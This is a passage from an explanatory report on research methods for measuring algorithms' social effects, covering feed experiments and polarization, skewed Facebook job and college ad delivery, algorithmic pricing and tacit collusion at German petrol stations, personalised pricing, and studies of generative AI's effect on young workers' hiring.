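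Small effects could also build up over time. If a feed raised polarization by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, the total would reach 0.4 after ten years. Even the echo-chamber experiment would probably not have detected a single three-month increase, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.019. Each increase might instead fade before the next, and none of these studies lasted long enough to tell. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X algorithm study works, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

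Some effects may be visible only in the pattern of who talks to whom. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to find that a chronological feed would make the debate on X less divided into separate camps, even though the experiment there found no change in individuals' polarization. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how people react to what they see.

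Researchers can also study changes to a whole platform. In January 2018 Facebook began giving priority to posts from friends and family over those from publishers and other public pages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares what users saw with a forecast based on earlier trends. It finds a very large, lasting effect on the share of political posts in the feed, though the number of political posts barely changed. Everyone got the new feed at about the same time, so the study uses the forecast in place of a comparison group. It did not measure whether the change affected users' beliefs.

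These limits are a reason for caution about null results, but they are not evidence of harm. Affective polarization in the United States has been rising for about four decades, since well before social media feeds existed. The experiments can't rule out that feeds sped it up.

### How Facebook chose who saw a job advert

Adverts compete for each user's attention in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

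total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose an employer bids $5 for a click, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving out the quality score, the advert is worth 10 cents when shown to a man and 5 cents when shown to a woman. If a rival advert is worth 7 cents for everyone, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. An accurate prediction of a modest difference can therefore exclude one group completely, even if the employer wanted to reach both.

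Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that Facebook's system skewed who saw adverts. They bought adverts as ordinary customers for a little over $8,500 and ran them at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, changing only the text or picture. Any difference in who saw the adverts therefore had to come from how Facebook and its users responded to the content.

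To separate Facebook's predictions from users' reactions, they also made stereotypically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while software could still detect the image. Facebook delivered the male and female versions to significantly different audiences, which suggests that it classified the pictures automatically and did not just learn from clicks.

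Facebook reported the sex of the people an advert reached but not their race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They built an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then used Facebook's reports on location to infer the race of the people who had seen each advert.

| Job advertised | Most skewed results |
|---|---|
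| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

The same advert's audience also varied with its budget, from over 55% male on a very small budget to under 45% male on a large one, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own adverts and may not be typical of job adverts on Facebook.

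### Later audits of jobs and colleges

A company could attribute differences in who sees a job advert to men and women having different qualifications or wanting different jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for qualifications by pairing adverts for jobs that required the same qualifications but were at employers with different proportions of men and women on their staff. Qualifications could not explain any remaining difference between the paired adverts' audiences.

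Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, adapted this method to colleges. Black people make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that were similarly easy to get into and also taught online. With neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit adverts to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the adverts used pictures like those in the colleges' own marketing.

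Skewed delivery of job adverts means that some people never see an opportunity, while the harm from college adverts may come from seeing them too often, since some for-profit colleges leave graduates with poor job prospects. Neither audit measured how many people took a worse job or course as a result, so the skew in delivery is much better established than the harm it causes.

These studies examine both bias and wider social effects. They compare outcomes between groups, and they measure the effect of an everyday product that may be predicting clicks correctly.

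### A smaller gap and a smaller audience

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing adverts. It later applied the change to adverts for jobs and credit, but the 2024 college audit found that education was still not covered. The settlement measures what it calls variance:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

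The eligible share is a group's share of all advert views by people in the target audience over the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of views of the advert being measured. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance for sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views.

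Imana, Shen and colleagues found several weaknesses in this target. It counts views instead of people, so Meta can meet it by showing an advert repeatedly to the same women. An advert with 1,000 views also counts as much as one with a million. Meta can also close a gap by reducing access for the group that had more. For example, if the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an advert is shown once each to 600 men and 400 women, cutting the number of men to 400 brings the variance to zero without reaching any more women.

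The researchers then ran identical adverts with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. Splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's method did. The trade-off therefore came from Meta's design, and measuring only the gap between groups would not have revealed it.

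### Who controls the data

Companies hold the records and decide most of what outsiders can study. In the 2020 project, the academics had the final say over what they published. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* says Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

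Independent researchers have limited access to platforms and their data. Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, where most people use social media. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Advert auditors can see only what Meta tells its customers. Even the official reviewer of Meta's settlement, who is paid by Meta, works from summary figures that the company supplies and receives no data on costs.

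The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers can ask for public data. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data to study risks to society in the EU, such as harm to elections. A platform can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

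In practice, researchers have had poor access even to public data. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less open and that Facebook had not updated an important dataset since 2022. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Act gives researchers a right to data but does not let them change anyone's feed. To run an experiment, they still need the company's cooperation or volunteers willing to switch settings or install an extension.

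## Economic studies of pricing algorithms and work

Experiments on individual users work less well for prices than for feeds, because one seller's price rise can lead its rivals to raise theirs too, so economists usually compare whole markets. To study jobs, they compare occupations or employers that a technology affects to different degrees.

### How two sellers can raise prices without agreeing

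Suppose two shops on an island sell the same gas canister, which costs them $5. Every day 100 customers buy one each. Each shop charges either $7 or $8. If the prices are equal, each shop gets half the customers; otherwise, the cheaper shop gets 90.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $8 | $150 | $150 |
| $7 | $8 | $180 | $30 |
| $8 | $7 | $30 | $180 |
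| $7 | $7 | $100 | $100 |

On any single day, a shop earns more by charging $7 than $8, whatever the other shop does. Competition therefore keeps the price at $7, even though both shops would earn more if they both charged $8.

Now suppose both shops open for ten hours and use software that checks the rival's price every hour and matches any cut for the rest of the day. A shop that cuts its price to $7 earns $18 instead of $15 in the first hour. Then the rival matches the cut, and the shop earns $10 an hour for the other nine hours, for a total of $108 that day instead of $150. Neither shop has a reason to cut its price, so every customer pays an extra dollar, although the owners have never spoken to each other. If the owners checked prices by hand once a week, a shop could cut its price and earn an extra $30 a day for a week before the other responded.

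Pricing software may not be enough to keep prices high if only one shop has it. That shop can undercut a competitor and keep the extra customers until the competitor's owner notices.

### Simulated sellers

A person had to write the matching rule in that example. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would arrive at something similar by itself. They simulated a market with a few competing sellers and let a program repeatedly set each seller's price.

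The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. For every situation, such as a particular pair of prices in the previous round, the program stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

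Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The last term matters most for prices. A price cut may bring a good profit now, but if the rival always responds with its own cut, the program ends up in a less profitable situation and lowers its estimate of the value of cutting.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they changed the number of sellers, gave the sellers different costs or demand, or added uncertainty.

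The simulation shows that simple software can learn to keep prices high, but a real shop would have trouble training it. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a shop that changed its price every five minutes, day and night, would complete only about 105,000 a year. A company could train the program in a simulation first, though its real rivals might not behave like the simulated ones.

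### German petrol stations

Researchers can look for the effect in a real market by studying petrol stations. Harrington (2024) notes that stations may change their prices several times a day, which gives software companies an opportunity to sell them pricing software. Many German stations adopted software from one such company, a2i Systems. Germany also has a detailed public record of prices at every station.

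Algorithmic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore identifies adopters by sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. A station that changed its pricing for some other reason would be wrongly counted as an adopter.

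Simply comparing adopters with other stations could also be misleading, because owners might buy the software where they already expect profits to rise. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters. A brand-wide decision makes a station more likely to adopt the software, but it should have little to do with local conditions at that station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated the effect on margins, meaning the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it:

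| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Only one station, which adopts | No increase |
| More than one station, average effect of adoption | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

A later version of the study, which Harrington quotes, found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted pricing algorithms.

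The best reason to think that the software weakened competition is that margins did not rise at stations without a local rival. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. Any other changes that a brand's headquarters made that year could explain the result only if they also raised margins solely where every local rival had adopted the software. The study provides less evidence about how the software weakened competition. The programs may have learned to keep prices high, as in the simulations, or may have matched price cuts too quickly for anyone to profit from them.

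A 28% rise in margins produces a much smaller percentage rise in price. If a station's margin were eight cents a litre, the increase would be about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice it, and researchers would not find it by comparing demographic groups, since everyone at the pump pays the same price.

Pricing software can also help customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that landlords who use it adjust rents to market conditions faster, which can lower rents in a downturn. He also describes theoretical models in which better forecasts make a cartel less stable, because its members can see when secretly undercutting the others would be most profitable.

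### Prices set for one shopper

The German software set one price for everyone at the pump, but a company can also use what it knows about a customer to set a price for that person, a practice the FTC calls surveillance pricing. In January 2025 the FTC, which had brought the case against Rite Aid, published early findings from a study of the practice, based on information it had ordered from eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice. FTC staff reported that such tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that the suppliers had worked with at least 250 businesses. To protect trade secrets, the staff gave hypothetical examples, such as a website that shows more expensive baby thermometers to someone it has identified as a new parent.

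The findings show what the tools can do, but not how many shoppers paid higher or lower prices because of personal data.

In a field test published in December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers look up groceries on the delivery service Instacart. When volunteers checked the same items from the same shop at the same time, about three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the gap between the highest and lowest reached 23%. These differences don't necessarily mean that prices were personalised. Instacart said it had been running random price tests that used no personal data, and it ended them later that month. If the prices were random, no group of customers would have paid more on average than another.

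In an older experiment, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) tested personalised pricing directly at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, whose customers are employers. They charged new customers random prices, used the results to predict what each kind of customer would pay, and then tested the personalised prices on further customers. Personalisation raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a whole were worse off, although more than 60% of them benefited. If, say, six customers each save $5 and four each pay $20 more, most of them gain but the group loses $50. The experiment gives strong evidence about one website, but shoppers buying food may respond quite differently from employers buying job adverts.

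### Three studies of young workers

Research on work has focused on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or pictures. Three studies from the second half of 2026 examine what has happened to young people's jobs since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each sorts occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work generative AI could do or help with.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues used official records of people starting and leaving jobs in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post from France's central bank, the Banque de France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives further figures from the French research. In November, CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported the results of the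 third study, by Statistics Canada.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, to June 2026 | Official records of permanent contracts, 2019 to March 2026, and a survey of firms | Labour force surveys, 2006 to August 2026 |
| Young workers | Aged 22–25 | Aged 21–29 | Aged 15–29 |
| Main comparison | Same ages in less exposed jobs | Same ages in the least exposed jobs | Same ages in jobs with low exposure, and earlier trends |
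| More exposed jobs | Employment down about 11% | Permanent hires down 28% | Hiring rate down from 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | Employment up about 10% | Permanent hires down 7.5% | Hiring rate down from 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American study is best known for finding that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (89 compared with 110 in the table). Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

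### Why the three results differ

The studies measure different things, and a fall in hiring need not reduce the number of people in work by much if fewer people also leave. In France, departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations. If a company with 100 young employees normally had 30 join and 30 leave each year, a 28% fall in joiners and a 23% fall in leavers would mean that about 22 joined and 23 left. The company would shrink by only one or two people, but a graduate looking for a first job would have eight fewer openings there. This may help explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

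The Canadian figures show the opposite pattern. Youth hiring rates fell by about 18% in jobs with low exposure to AI and by only about 6% in jobs where AI might replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, told The Canadian Press that American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration had also affected the job market, which makes any effect of AI hard to isolate. The choice of starting date matters as well. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when companies may have hired too many people, so its later fall from 2.5% to 1.9% may not be an effect of AI.

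The studies may disagree partly because they cover different workers. The Canadian group includes teenagers, many of whom probably work in shops and restaurants, so it could hide a problem among new graduates. The American sample includes only full-time workers at firms that stayed in ADP's records, and it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. Swedish records avoid this problem because they cover the whole workforce. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs in Sweden fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer. The Swedish records end in June 2025, a year before the American ones, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the Swedish result suggests that the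 gap is not specific to ADP's customers.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. When they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall halved to nine points. When they also allowed for interest rates and working from home, it was eight points, with a margin of error from a fall of 19 points to a rise of three. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly does the work of junior graduates, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

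Some of the divergence between occupations also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Two findings point to an AI effect. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to complete tasks for them, with no similar decline in jobs where people mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

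A fall in hiring without mass layoffs does not point specifically to AI either. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring, but hiring in Canada fell in jobs of every kind.

### Why exposure does not prove use

An exposure score estimates what AI could do in an occupation, but does not show whether anyone there uses it. Translators are among the most exposed workers in France, but a translation agency might have stopped hiring because it lost a large client rather than because of AI. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, so most still did not use it. *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026) reports that a quarter of users applied it to almost none of their tasks.

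Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify firms that had adopted generative AI by searching job adverts for positions meant to build it into the business. They then followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. After a firm adopted AI, its junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that had not, while its senior employment hardly changed. This is closer to measuring use, but a firm that hires people to introduce AI may be reorganising in other ways, and the method misses firms whose staff start using a chatbot without such hiring.

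Studies of AI in actual use have also found benefits. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both employment and sales. The effect depended on how firms used AI, with employment growing when they used it for computer security, for example, and shrinking when they used it for administration. In the American payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed jobs rose by about 10%, though this does not show that AI caused the increase.

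Customers may have gained less so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, in which 31% of those using generative AI had seen productivity gains. But the firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly over the next three years, and they expected a moderately negative effect on employment.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on jobs.

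### How far this applies to consumer products

The three studies of young workers provide little evidence about facial recognition or other software built into consumer products. They score jobs by what generative AI can do, and a phone's face lock only replaces a passcode. The identity checks on drivers affect who can work, but the studies do not measure this. The paper by Aghion and colleagues is somewhat more relevant because it covers AI that firms adopted before ChatGPT, though it concerns tools that businesses use internally.

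Researchers could still borrow the methods, for example by using difference-in-differences to test whether supermarkets that install facial recognition go on to employ fewer security guards. They would need to know when each shop switched the system on, and Assad and colleagues had the same difficulty with petrol stations.

### Comparison with a facial recognition benchmark

Research budgets are rarely public, so the costs in this table are rough judgements based on what each kind of study needs.

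| | Facial recognition benchmark | Pricing simulation | Petrol station study | Payroll study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once the images exist | Low | Moderate, mostly researchers' time | Moderate, if the payroll company cooperates |
| Time | Days for a small test | Days or weeks | Years | Years of records, then regular updates |
| Data | Labelled face images and the software | None from real firms | Public prices, with adoption inferred | Private payroll records |
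| Certainty about cause | High for errors on the test images, lower for why they occur | High inside the simulated market | Fairly high, if the headquarters method is sound | Low |

A benchmark saves work mainly for people who use it after somebody else has built it. NIST could run its 2019 tests because the US government already held the photographs. With such a collection, a researcher can run two programs on the same images and be sure that any difference in their scores comes from the programs. Economists can't make the same comparison for pricing software, because they can't observe the same town at the same time both with and without it.

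The petrol study took much longer. The software spread in 2017, the estimates of 9% and 28% came in 2020, and the final article appeared in 2024. A company could have replaced its software several times by then. Drivers would keep paying the higher prices while a regulator waited for this kind of proof, but acting on the simulations alone might lead it to ban harmless software.

A benchmark could not have found the rise in petrol margins, because the software made no mistake that a test could count. The study was possible because a German rule requires petrol stations to report their price changes to a public authority. The rule did not require them to report which pricing software they used, so Assad and colleagues had to guess.
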